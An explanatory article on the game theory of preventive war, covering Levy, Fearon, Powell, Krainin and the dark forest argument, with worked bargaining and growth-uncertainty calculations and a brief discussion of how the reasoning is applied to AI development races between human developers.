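# Striking First Before a Rival Overtakes: The Effects of Fast Growth and Late Information

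## Striking first against a rising rival: the basic ideas

Historians of war and game theorists have both studied the choice a stronger party (the leader) faces when a weaker one (the challenger) is growing faster and may overtake it. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A leader four times as capable as its challenger, for example, has three options. It can strike now, while it would probably win. It can bargain, offering the challenger a share of whatever they dispute in return for peace. Or it can wait and deal with the challenger later from a worse position.

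Game Theory 101's *Preventive War*, a teaching page, explains that a declining state attacks if it would rather bear the losses of war now, while the terms are good, than accept a peace on bad terms later. William Perry, the US secretary of defense, reasoned this way in 1994, when North Korea threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Military Strategy Magazine, Perry urged President Clinton to order air strikes on the nuclear facilities at Yongbyon. He argued that an attack would be even more dangerous in two to three years, when North Korea would be making a dozen bombs a year. No strike followed, and that October the two governments signed an agreement to freeze North Korea's nuclear programme.

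### Preventive and pre-emptive strikes

A party makes a preventive strike to avoid facing a stronger rival later. It makes a pre-emptive strike because it believes the other side is about to strike. "Striking first" covers both. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), illustrates the difference with two Israeli attacks. The bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, because the danger was what Iraq might build. The attack on Egyptian airfields in 1967 was pre-emptive.

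Levy explains in *Preventive War*, a later article, that a pre-emptor does not want war but sees no way to avoid it, and hopes to gain by striking first. A preventer does want war soon, because it expects a worse one later. Proof that the other side has no plans to attack should therefore calm a pre-emptor, but it does much less to reassure a preventer, which worries about what the rival will be able to do in five years, under leaders who may not yet hold office.

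"Preventive" describes a motive, and a government with that motive need not fire the first shot. According to Levy, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted that Russia mobilise first so that it would be blamed. Levy therefore prefers to speak of a preventive motivation, present to varying degrees in many wars, rather than of preventive war as a type. A government can also have both motives at once, which Levy considers particularly destabilising.

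### What makes the preventive motive stronger

Levy says the strength of the motive depends on how fast the leader expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely it thinks a later war is, and how likely it is to win a war now with acceptable losses.

Decline here is relative, so a leader whose forces grow every year is still declining if the challenger's grow faster. A quick shift in power leaves less time to arm, find allies or come to terms. Levy adds that leaders who cannot tell how far a rival will rise treat the speed of its rise as a clue.

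The expected margin of inferiority covers the leader's prospects in a later war, which Levy does not list separately. The larger the margin, the worse the leader's odds if war comes, and the more it must concede to avoid one. A challenger that will only catch up is therefore less frightening than one that will end up four times as strong. Even a small shift in power can alarm a leader if it takes the challenger past a military threshold, the clearest case being the acquisition of nuclear weapons.

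A declining state has little reason to strike first if a later war is unlikely. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without a fight, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons. Levy cites these cases to show that decline alone does not lead a state to strike first.

The chance of winning now has a less simple effect. Weak states rarely start preventive wars, because they would probably lose; Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the best-known exception. But Levy points out that an enormous lead also weakens the motive, because a leader that is sure to beat a small, growing opponent is in no immediate danger. Levy also holds that the motive is weakest when the two sides are nearly equal. If both observations are right, the dangerous range lies in between, where the leader can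 still expect to win but can already see its advantage ending.

Instead of striking first, a declining state can build up its arms, look for allies or revive its economy, though Levy suspects that great powers hesitate to trust allies with their long-term security. War is uncertain, and Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". Waiting is uncertain too, because the declining state does not know how far it will fall or what its rival will want.

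### Turning capability into a chance of winning

To compare these courses in numbers, one needs a rule that links strength to the odds of victory. Let R, the capability ratio, be the leader's capability divided by the challenger's. A simple rule gives the leader's chance of winning a war, p, as

p = R / (R + 1).

With R = 4 the leader wins with probability 4/5, or 0.8. At parity, R = 1, each side wins half the time. Suppose that the challenger doubles its capability every year while the leader stands still:

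| Year | R | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

In four years the two sides have changed places. The odds move fastest around parity, where one doubling by the challenger lowers the leader's odds by about 17 percentage points. For a leader with R = 64, one doubling lowers them by only 1.5 points, from 98.5% to 97%. This fits Levy's remark that a very large lead removes the urgency.

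The rule is a modelling choice rather than a law of war. An alternative uses the square of the ratio, R²/(R² + 1). It also gives 0.5 at parity, but it gives a leader with R = 4 a 0.94 chance of winning, so the same two years of waiting lowers that chance by 44 points, compared with 30 under the simple rule. The squared rule better fits the view that small advantages in strength decide wars, and it strengthens the case for striking early. Both rules leave out geography, surprise, allies and the quality of defences. They also describe a whole war, not the chance that a single strike disables its target, which can be low even for a much stronger attacker.

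### Five terms from game theory

A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party. Suppose the leader and the challenger dispute something worth 100. If they go to war, the winner takes all of it, and each side suffers losses worth 15. The payoff is then 85 for the winner and −15 for the loser.

*Expected value* is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For the leader, war today has an expected value of 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × (−15) = 65. War in two years, at parity, has an expected value of 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × (−15) = 35.

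These figures show why the choice is hard. The comparisons here count only the leader's final outcome, not what it enjoys while it waits. If the challenger will never press its advantage, peace leaves the leader with the full 100, and waiting beats striking as long as the chance of a later war is below about 54%. But a challenger that has drawn level may demand half of the prize in exchange for peace. The leader then gets 50 from peace and 35 from war, both less than the 65 it can expect from striking today. A permanent split of 80 for the leader and 20 for the challenger would be better for both than war today, which is worth only 5 to the challenger. But the challenger cannot bind itself to keep such a deal once it is stronger, which is known as the commitment problem.

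The *discount factor*, δ, is what a payoff one period from now is worth today, as a share of its full value. With δ = 0.9 a year, a payoff of 50 is worth 45 now if it comes next year and 40.5 if it comes in two years. In this problem, patience often favours striking first, because a patient leader gives more weight to the years after it has lost its lead. Levy makes a related point about elected politicians, who suffer the political damage from a war they start now and can leave the harm from delay to their successors.

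A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice. If everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by moving to the left, so driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is driving on the left. A game can have several equilibria, some worse for everyone than others, and an equilibrium can last simply because each party expects the others to stick to it.

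*Private information* is something that one party knows and the other does not. A challenger with a secret weapons programme knows how fast it is growing, while the leader has to guess. The leader cannot rely on what the challenger says, because the challenger may want to look weak until it is safe, or strong enough to deter an attack.

### The dark forest argument

The best-known argument for striking first on such grounds comes from *The Dark Forest*, a novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin. An elderly scientist proposes a science of "cosmic sociology" to a younger colleague, based on two axioms (Liu 2015, *The Dark Forest, Prologue*, an excerpt from the English translation). The first is that "survival is the primary need of civilization", and the second is that civilisations keep growing while the total amount of matter in the universe stays the same. The scientist says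 that deriving the science from these axioms also requires two concepts, the "chain of suspicion" and the "technological explosion", and leaves the colleague to work out the rest.

The chain of suspicion begins when one civilisation learns of another and cannot tell whether it is friendly. Even if the second civilisation is friendly, it cannot know that the first is, and might attack out of fear. The first can foresee this, so it has reason to fear even a peaceful neighbour, and so on without end. Talking does not help much because, as changkun observes in the online essay *Dark Forest Theory*, a hostile civilisation could send the same declaration of peace as a harmless one. Distance and an alien biology make trust harder still, according to Discover's *China's 'Dark Forest' Answer to 'Star Wars' Optimism*.

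The technological explosion is the possibility that a weak civilisation leaps ahead in a short time. An enormous lead is then no longer reassuring, as it is in Levy's account, because a civilisation that poses no threat today might pose a mortal one before anybody notices. According to the dark forest argument, a civilisation should therefore hide, and should destroy any other that it finds. Liu compares civilisations to armed hunters moving silently through a forest at night. If other civilisations are hiding, that would also answer the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of aliens if they are likely to exist.

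In the terms used above, the chain of suspicion gives a civilisation a pre-emptive motive to attack, and the technological explosion gives it a preventive one. Unlike the ordinary theory of preventive war, the argument combines fast growth with delayed information. Light from a civilisation 50 light years away shows it as it was 50 years ago. An attack launched today at close to the speed of light would take about another 50 years to arrive, so the target would have had about a century to grow since the moment the attacker observed. If the target doubled its capability every 50 years, an attacker that believed it was four times as strong would meet an equal.

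The delay increases the fear, but it also makes a first strike less reliable. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XVI* notes that an attacking fleet's technology would not advance during the journey, while the defenders would have decades or centuries to improve theirs. A civilisation that reasons this way may well decide to stay hidden and attack nobody. Hiding and striking are therefore separate recommendations. Formal versions of the argument include changkun's essay, Navarro and Pereau's *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, and Dam's *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), which compares sixteen treatments of the decision.

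People apply this reasoning to AI because it seems to combine fast growth with late information. AI systems improve quickly, and if they come to do much of the research that improves them, a developer that is behind today could leap ahead. Developers can also train a system in private, so that rivals learn of it late. Some people fear that whoever gets there first would win a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A "strike" here may mean very different things, from a company releasing a product early to a state sabotaging a rival's data centres. The analogy is loose in other ways too. AI developers share a planet, hire one another's staff and can exchange messages in under a second, and governments can send inspectors. Liu did not extend the argument to dealings among humans. In a postscript that Discover quotes, he recommends suspicion towards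 the stars but trust between the peoples of the Earth.

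## When overtaking is certain: why a bargain can fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that can foresee how a war would probably end should both do better by settling on something close to that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) treats the fact that wars happen anyway as the central puzzle about war. Fearon imagines two sides dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. These splits make up the *bargaining range*. Unequal opponents also have a bargaining range. The side more likely to win can demand a larger share, but its strength alone gives it no reason to fight for that share.

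Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that, in widely used textbooks, this view of war as a failure of bargaining has replaced the older view that states simply fight for gain. They see the main challenge coming from researchers who doubt that leaders decide so rationally.

Fearon argues that a leader's expectation of being overtaken does not explain a war by itself. The challenger does not want a war while it is weak, so it should be willing to offer concessions, now and in later years, that make an attack unattractive. An explanation has to show why no such offer works, even if neither side has any secrets and both know exactly how their strength will change.

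### A promise the challenger will not keep

Fearon's answer is the commitment problem. No court or police force will hold the challenger to its promises once it is strong enough to get better terms. The leader foresees this and attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. It may do so even if it is sure that the challenger would never attack.

In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's rise. Russia had good reason to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia could have pushed harder there, and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it. Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He does not claim that Russia's inability to bind itself caused the war on its own, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But fear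 of Russian growth made them more willing to risk war.

The leader also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would not need to fight now. But fighting will be a worse option next year than it is now, so the leader will prefer to accept the worse terms.

### The strike condition, step by step

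Suppose the disputed prize yields 1 a year forever. The winner of a war takes all of it from then on, and a war imposes a one-time loss of c on the leader. Each year the challenger proposes a division, and the leader either accepts it or goes to war. The leader's chance of winning is p1 this year and a lower p2 in every later year.

With a discount factor of δ, the whole stream is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). War this year is therefore worth

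p1/(1 − δ) − c

to the leader. Next year, war will be worth p2/(1 − δ) − c. The challenger will then offer exactly that much, because the leader will accept it and the challenger has no reason to offer more. The most that the challenger can add is the whole of this year's prize, which is 1. So the best peace that the leader can hope for is worth

1 + δ[p2/(1 − δ) − c].

The leader fights if war this year is worth more. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

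δ(p1 − p2) > (1 − δ)[1 − p1 + c(1 − δ)].

Fearon derives the same condition but writes it with the rising side's chance of winning instead of the declining side's. After dividing by (1 − δ), the left side is what the leader loses in all later years because its chance of winning has fallen. The right side is what it gains by waiting one year, when it gets the whole of this year's prize instead of a p1 chance of it and puts off the cost of war.

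With δ = 0.9, for example, the whole prize is worth 10. A leader with R = 4 has p1 = 0.8, so if c = 2, fighting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (10 × p2 − 2) = 9 × p2 − 0.8. If p2 is below about 0.756, this is less than 6 and no deal is possible. Under the simple rule p = R/(R + 1), p2 is that low if R falls from 4 to below about 3.1 in one year. For this to happen, the challenger has to grow about 29% more than the leader, which is a growth gap, μ, of about 0.26 in logarithms.

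The leader in this example fights even though it is never overtaken and would still be three times as strong as the challenger after the shift. It fights because a small permanent loss outweighs one good year.

| δ | c | Value of war now | No deal if p2 is below | R falls from 4 to below | Growth gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 6 | 0.756 | 3.1 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.722 | 2.6 | 0.43 |
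| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 0.650 | 1.9 | 0.77 |

Raising the cost of war from 2 to 5 halves war's value to the leader, but the leader still fights over a fairly modest shift. The cost has so little effect because the later peace will be no better for the leader than a later war, so waiting a year saves only a tenth of the cost. The leader's patience has a larger effect. With δ = 0.8, the leader cares less about the distant future, and the whole prize is worth only 5, so the same cost of 2 is also a larger share of it.

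The formula does not apply when p2 is below c(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, this threshold is 0.2 for a cost of 2 and 0.5 for a cost of 5. Below it, a later war would be worth less than nothing to the leader, so the challenger could take everything without a fight, and further decline would make no difference. The leader therefore compares war today, worth 8 − c, with one last year of the whole prize, worth 1. If war costs 7 or more, it never strikes, however steep its decline. At c = 7.5, applying the formula anyway would wrongly imply war for any p2 below about 0.69, though war is worth only 0.5 and waiting is worth 1.

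### Fast shifts and long ones

Suppose the challenger doubles its capability once and then stops, so that R falls from 4 to 2 and the leader's chance of winning a war falls from 0.8 to 0.67. If this happens within a year, waiting is worth at most 5.2 to the leader, and war is worth 6. If the challenger could bind itself to give the leader 60% of the prize every year, the deal would also be worth 6 to the leader. It would be worth 4 to the challenger, which could expect at most 2 from a war. But after doubling, the challenger will offer only about 47%.

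If the same doubling takes three years, at an even rate, there is no war. The challenger can offer the leader about 96% of the prize in each of those years and 47% from then on, which is worth exactly 6. The leader ends up just as weak as it does when the doubling is faster, but the challenger has three years to make concessions, and the leader's odds never drop far in any one of them.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, puts the point more generally. A challenger can credibly promise only the future prize minus what it could get by fighting. Bargaining fails if the shift in power in one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the whole prize minus what the two sides together could expect from war.

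A leader can tolerate much faster growth by the challenger if the leader makes the offers. In the examples so far, the challenger makes them, so it keeps the surplus that the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's model of preventive war, the declining side makes the offers and keeps the surplus. If the leader makes the offers in the running example, and the challenger also loses 2 by fighting, the surplus is 4. The leader then prefers war only if R falls from 4 to below about 0.55 in a single year.

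Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) models shifts that go on for many periods and finds that even slow ones can cause war if they last long enough, although the results above suggest that slow growth is safe. In the running example, suppose the leader makes the offers and the challenger doubles every year. No single doubling is large enough to cause war by Powell's test. If the challenger stops after four doublings, the leader's best plan is to take the whole prize for four years and then give the challenger just enough to keep it from fighting. That plan is worth about 6.06, slightly more than war. With a fifth doubling, the best plan is worth only 5.93, which is less than war, so the leader strikes at the start.

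A bargain can fail because small steps in the challenger's growth add up. Once strong, the challenger will insist on at least what it could win by fighting, and no earlier promise can change that. This future claim reduces what peace is worth to the leader today. A long rise makes the claim larger, and even taking the whole prize in the meantime may not make up for the leader's later loss.

Patient sides can go to war over change much more gradual than annual doubling. Suppose that δ = 0.98 and that each side's losses from war equal a fifth of the whole prize, as before. The leader then strikes in the first year if the challenger gains 16% a year on it for twenty years, but prefers peace if the same total gain takes forty years. Speed still matters in Krainin's setting, but one has to judge it over the whole rise, together with how much the two sides care about the distant future.

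### Ways to rescue the bargain

In the derivation, the challenger can hand over at most one year's prize each year. If it could pay in advance for future years, the problem would disappear. In the one-year doubling case, the leader is short by only 0.8, and the challenger would gladly borrow that much or give up something of equal value in another dispute. Governments have sometimes made such payments. Fearon mentions that the United States considered buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. But the payment has to arrive before the shift, and a poor challenger may find nobody willing to lend against its future gains.

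Sometimes the prize is hard to divide, as when two princes want one throne. Fearon accepts this as a possible cause of war but doubts that it is common, since rivals can take turns, pay each other off or draw lots. Powell goes further and argues that an indivisible prize is another case of the commitment problem. A war over a throne is a kind of lottery, and a destructive one. Both sides would do better to hold a peaceful lottery with the same odds, but the loser might refuse to accept the result.

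The most serious objection is that the derivation treats power as fixed in advance, although a challenger can bargain over its own strength as well as over the prize. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) includes this in a two-period model where the sides divide both a territory and the resources that decide who would win a war. In the basic version they never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. The challenger gives up some of its future strength now, which makes its promise believable because it will lack the means to break it.

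The sacrifice need not be large, as the running example suggests, where a challenger about to double its capability in one year can keep the peace by spreading the growth over three. But an agreement to grow slowly is only another promise if the challenger can speed up again whenever it likes. Giving up territory or destroying weapons is more convincing because both take time to reverse.

Chadefaux gives real examples of such agreements, including the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962 and the demilitarised zone that the victors of the First World War imposed on the German Rhineland. Such a guarantee can fail, as it did in the Rhineland when Germany sent troops back in 1936 and nobody stopped them. Fearon reads the old European practice of "compensation" in a similar way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reasons to attack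 it.

Chadefaux also explains why states do not always make such deals. A country that disarms to reassure one neighbour may tempt another to attack, and a government that gives up territory may lose office. The things that make a state strong, such as its industry, often make it rich as well, so giving them up would reduce both its wealth and its security. Chadefaux finds that bargaining over power can also break down if one side cares more about the future than the other.

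Conceding power is dangerous because each concession weakens the side that makes it and invites another demand. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union attacked. But Powell describes a later result by Fearon showing that a series of concessions need not lead to war. If each piece of territory changes the odds of winning only slightly, the stronger side keeps its demands small enough that the other prefers conceding to fighting. War requires a jump in the odds, such as the loss of a mountain pass might cause. According to Powell, the jump has to be large if war does lasting damage. If war would permanently destroy a fifth of the prize, the odds have to shift by at least 25 percentage points.

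A challenger can also make itself less worth attacking. In the model of *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), a rising power keeps a trade barrier that harms both countries because the barrier reduces what the declining power could gain by winning a trade war. Removing it would make both countries richer in the short run but make a preventive trade war more tempting.

A leader that could hold its position may still strike because holding it is expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". Powell treats this expense as a separate cause of war, in which the leader weighs paying for an endless arms race against fighting to try to remove the threat permanently.

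The derivation also assumes that growth comes from outside the game, as when one economy expands faster than another. Monteiro points out in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that such shifts are seldom both large and fast, and that most large, fast shifts in power come from military investments the challenger chooses to make.

### When the weaker, rising side wants war

In the models of Fearon and Powell, a rising state wants to keep the peace because it will be stronger later. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, reach a different result by letting the size of the prize depend on what the challenger invests. In their model, the leader controls markets and raw materials that the challenger needs. The commitment problem is now the leader's, because it cannot bind itself not to use that control to take a share of what the challenger produces or to hold back growth that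 might one day threaten it.

A weak challenger can protect only a small part of its output, so it has little reason to invest. Suppose an investment of I produces 2√I. A challenger that could keep all its output would invest 1, produce 2 and gain 1. If R = 4, the challenger has a 20% chance of winning a war, and in the model it expects to keep about 20% of its output. It then invests only 0.04 and produces 0.4, a net gain of 0.36 for the two sides together. At even odds, the net gain would be 0.75. Peace between very unequal sides can therefore waste most of what the challenger's economy could yield, while the winner of a war could invest in full. War breaks out when the two sides would lose more from this waste than from fighting.

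A weak challenger may fight despite poor odds because the terms it gets in peace are also poor. It has no reason to delay the war until it is strong, because by then it can get good terms without fighting. Any war over growth therefore comes before the challenger rises.

Monteiro and Debs apply this to Japan and Germany in 1941. Japan's economy had grown from 15% the size of America's in 1929 to 23% in 1940, and Germany's from 31% in 1929 to 43% in 1938. Both depended on resources that the United States controlled, Japan on oil and Germany, in the 1920s, on loans. When Japan moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States cut off Japan's oil supply, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

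The Japanese case supports the theory less clearly than these figures suggest. They cover Japan's growth before the embargo. Afterwards its leaders expected decline, so one can also see the attack as an ordinary preventive war by a state whose prospects were getting worse. The two readings differ over what caused the decline. Monteiro and Debs argue that American pressure helped cause it, so a leading state that holds a rival back to avoid a dangerous shift in power may bring on the war it fears. They argue that trade institutions such as the World Trade Organization reduce this risk by giving a powerful state more to lose if it singles out one country.

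## Fast growth and doubt about how fast

Most of the bargaining models in the last section assume that both sides know how fast the challenger will grow. A real leader has to estimate this, usually from a short record, and may get it badly wrong. Fast growth generally strengthens the case for striking first, but doubt about the growth rate can strengthen or weaken it.

### The time to overtaking

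The growth gap, μ, is the challenger's yearly growth rate minus the leader's, in logarithms. If it stays constant, the capability ratio after t years is R multiplied by e^(−μt). It falls to 1, and the challenger draws level, after

t = ln(R)/μ

years. A leader with R = 4 has about 13.9 years if μ = 0.1, which means that the challenger gains about 10.5% on it each year. If μ = 0.4, a yearly gain of about 49%, it has 3.5 years.

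The time before the rival overtakes grows only with the logarithm of the leader's lead. At μ = 0.4, doubling the lead from 4 to 8 gives the leader another 1.7 years, while halving the growth gap with the lead still at 4 gives it another 3.5.

The danger of war need not be greatest when the challenger overtakes the leader. Kim and Morrow (1992), in an article also called *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, argue that a predictable shift should affect a challenger's demands in the same way whether it brings the challenger to 70%, 100% or 130% of the leader's strength. The leader can grant better terms step by step as the challenger rises, so grievances need not build up before the two are equal. The running example is consistent with this, since the leader was willing to fight over a fall in R from 4 to about 3.

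Mesterton-Gibbons's *War and Power*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives a version of Kim and Morrow's model in which time runs continuously. The transition lasts from time −1 to time 1, and the sides are equal at time 0. The challenger can demand better terms at any moment. If the leader refuses, they fight, and the outcome fixes the terms for the rest of the period. If the leader gives in, it avoids the cost of war, C, but its terms worsen in step with its declining strength.

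For a leader that neither likes nor dislikes risk, a war that starts at time t yields an expected share of 1/2 − gt/6. Here g is the challenger's relative growth rate, on a scale from 0 to 1 that belongs to this model. Fixing the terms at time t instead of letting them slide saves the leader g(1 − t)²/12 over the remaining period. The leader resists as long as this is more than C, which is until

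t = 1 − √(12C/g).

With C = 0.05 and g = 0.3, the leader stops resisting at time −0.41, well before the challenger draws level. With g = 0.6 it resists until the two are equal, and with g = 0.9 until time 0.18, when the challenger is already ahead. In this model, faster growth therefore makes the leader willing to fight for longer, rather than bringing the danger forward, because a steeper decline makes it more valuable to fix the terms now.

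War also requires a challenger that presses its demands while the leader would still resist. Kim and Morrow find that, for typical values in their model, a faster-growing challenger is less willing to do so because it can wait until the leader gives in without a fight. Faster growth thus has opposite effects on the two sides' willingness to fight, and whether it makes war more likely has no general answer in the model.

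The leader's willingness to fight fades partly because nothing after time 1 counts, so it has less and less left to save. A leader that cared about the years after time 1 would resist for longer. The effect of the leader's attitude to risk also depends on the formula used to describe it. Mesterton-Gibbons uses a different formula from Kim and Morrow and reaches roughly the opposite conclusion about whether caution makes a leader resist for longer. The effect of growth is the same under both formulas.

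### When the leader is unsure of the growth gap

Suppose the leader's beliefs about μ follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. The challenger overtakes within t years if μt is more than ln(R). The chance of this is

Φ((mt − ln R)/(st)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. For R = 4 and a period of five years, the results are:

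| Standard deviation, s | Chance of overtaking if m = 0.1 | Chance of overtaking if m = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 19% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 28% | 66% |

The challenger needs a growth gap of at least 0.277 to overtake the leader within five years. If the leader's best guess of the gap is 0.1, it expects to stay ahead for those five years, and more doubt about the guess raises its estimate of the chance of being overtaken. If its best guess is 0.4, it expects to be overtaken, and more doubt lowers that estimate. With enough doubt, the estimated chance approaches 50% in both cases.

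This should give little comfort to a leader that expects to be overtaken. With m = 0.4, raising s from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the chance of overtaking, but it raises from 6% to 30% the chance that the challenger will be at least four times as strong as the leader after five years. If the leader mainly fears ending up far behind, doubt makes its position worse in both cases.

The formula treats the growth gap as unknown but constant. Actual growth also varies from year to year, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, show how the two kinds of uncertainty combine. They forecast the costs of 53 technologies, from milk production to DNA sequencing, using only the data available at past dates, and compared the forecasts with what happened. In their basic model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, so the shocks accumulate.

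If the yearly shocks have standard deviation σ and the forecaster has n years of data, the variance of the forecast error t years ahead is

σ²(t + t²/n),

apart from a correction for short records. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from having misjudged the trend, and it grows faster. The two are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back, and beyond that point the misjudged trend is the bigger problem.

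The same formula can describe a leader watching a challenger. If σ = 0.2 and the leader has watched for four years, its doubt about the trend is s = 0.2/√4 = 0.1. With future shocks included, this doubt raises the chance that the challenger is ahead in year five from 4% to 9% if m = 0.1, and lowers it from 89% to 82% if m = 0.4. The chance that the challenger has been ahead at some point by then is higher, because it can pass the leader and fall back.

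Farmer and Lafond also found that the fastest-improving technologies were the least predictable. The yearly shocks had a standard deviation of roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. Transistor costs fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.50 a year, and their shocks had a standard deviation of 0.24, while for American milk both figures were 0.02. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected this pattern. If rivals follow the same pattern, the growth of the challengers that worry a leader most is also the hardest for it to forecast.

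Good years tended to follow good years, and a model that ignored this predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. A leader that treats each year as independent will therefore be too sure of its forecast. But trends tended to last, and at long horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast. The evidence comes from the production costs of technologies chosen because they were clearly improving, so it supports the general shape of the uncertainty better than any particular number for states or companies.

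### The value of waiting a year

So far the leader has relied only on its present beliefs, but it can also wait and learn more. Suppose R = 4 and the growth gap is either 0.05 or 0.4, with equal probability. The challenger needs almost 28 years to draw level if the gap is 0.05, in which case a strike would gain nothing, but only 3.5 years if the gap is 0.4. The leader will learn which gap is correct if it watches for one year.

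Stopping a fast rival is worth S, and a strike costs K whether or not it works. As a rough measure of the chance that it works, take the leader's chance of winning a war, which is 0.8 today. Half of the time the strike hits a slow rival, so striking now is worth

0.4S − K.

After a year at a gap of 0.4, R has fallen to 2.68 and the leader's chance of success to 0.728. But the leader will then strike only if the rival is fast, so waiting is worth

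0.5 × (0.728S − K).

Waiting is better than striking now when K is more than about 0.07S. If S = 100 and K = 20, striking now is worth 20 and waiting is worth 26.4. If K = 5 instead, striking now is worth 35 and waiting is worth 33.9. When K is between 0.4S and 0.728S, striking now is worse than doing nothing, but the leader should still strike in a year if the rival turns out to be growing fast, and when K is above 0.728S, the leader should never strike.

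Waiting does well here because a year's delay lowers the leader's chance of success by only 7 percentage points, while half of all immediate strikes would be wasted. Fast growth is most dangerous when the leader is nearly certain of it, or when the rival can catch up before the leader learns anything. If the leader is already 90% sure that the rival is fast, waiting is better only when K is more than about 0.64S. If the fast rival would draw level within the year, the leader's chance of success falls to 0.5, and waiting at even odds is better only when K is more than 0.3S.

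It is optimistic to assume that one year is enough to show whether the rival is growing fast or slowly. Suppose the leader can measure the year's growth only with an error whose standard deviation is 0.3. If it judged the rival fast or slow by which of the two growth rates was closer to the measurement, it would be wrong 28% of the time. Even if it made the best possible use of the measurement, waiting would be better only when K was more than about 0.26S, nearly four times the original threshold. Poor information therefore weakens the case for waiting, even though it may seem a reason for caution.

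The example leaves out many other factors. The cost of a strike may rise over the year, as Perry expected it to in North Korea. The challenger may also use the year to harden its defences, hide its work or strike first. But waiting also gives the leader another year of peace, which the example doesn't count, and time to negotiate or speed up its own growth. A leader that strikes now gives up any chance of learning that the challenger would never have used its strength. A single strike may also be much less likely to succeed than the assumed probability of 0.8.

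### S-shaped growth

Exponential growth can't go on forever. Many technologies follow an S-shaped path, growing slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again near a ceiling. A leader who assumes that a rival's current growth rate will continue can therefore fear an overtaking that will never happen.

Suppose two rivals follow the same S-curve towards a ceiling of 1, but the challenger started later. The leader is at 0.8 and the challenger at 0.2, so R = 4. If a small newcomer on this curve grows at a rate of 0.4 a year, the challenger is now growing at 0.32 and the leader, which is close to the ceiling, at 0.08. These rates differ by 0.24, so the formula predicts that the challenger will overtake in 5.8 years. But the leader is still 1.36 times as strong by then, and the challenger never passes it. To overtake, the challenger would need a faster curve or a higher ceiling, and it is hard to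 infer the ceiling from the current growth rate. The leader still loses most of its advantage, which can be reason enough to strike.

The slow start of an S-curve can postpone a war. Krainin's model of long shifts, described in the last section, shows that a shift in power may cause war only after a delay, even when everyone can foresee the shift. The same can happen in the running example, with δ = 0.9 and a war cost of 2. Suppose the growth gap is 0.05 for three years and 0.4 after that. At the start, war is worth 6 to the leader and waiting is worth up to 6.33, so the two sides can make a deal. After three years, just before growth speeds up, war is worth 5.75 and waiting at most 5.48, so the leader strikes. Several years of peace with a rising rival are therefore weak evidence that the danger has passed.

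An observer may not know where a rival is on its growth curve. *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates civilisations that grow along S-curves, which differ in their speed and in the age at which they take off. A weak civilisation might be a slow grower, or a fast one that has yet to take off. Kuusela and Roy varied how likely a strong civilisation thought a weaker one was to surpass it, and computed the strong civilisation's best action.

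If the strong civilisation lost nothing by attacking, it always attacked. In another case, an attack would cause it a tenth of the loss that its own destruction would, and it thought there was an even chance that its rival could attack without any loss. It then never attacked if it put the chance of being surpassed below one half. Between one half and three quarters it attacked 3% to 6% of the time, and above three quarters 14% to 23% of the time. The margins of error are almost 25 percentage points either way, so the exact rates mean little.

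These simulations probably make waiting look better than it would be in practice. In them, an attack always destroys a weaker target within reach, so a civilisation that is barely ahead is as certain to succeed as one that is far ahead. But in the example with a one-year wait, the leader's odds get worse long before it is overtaken.

### Sudden jumps

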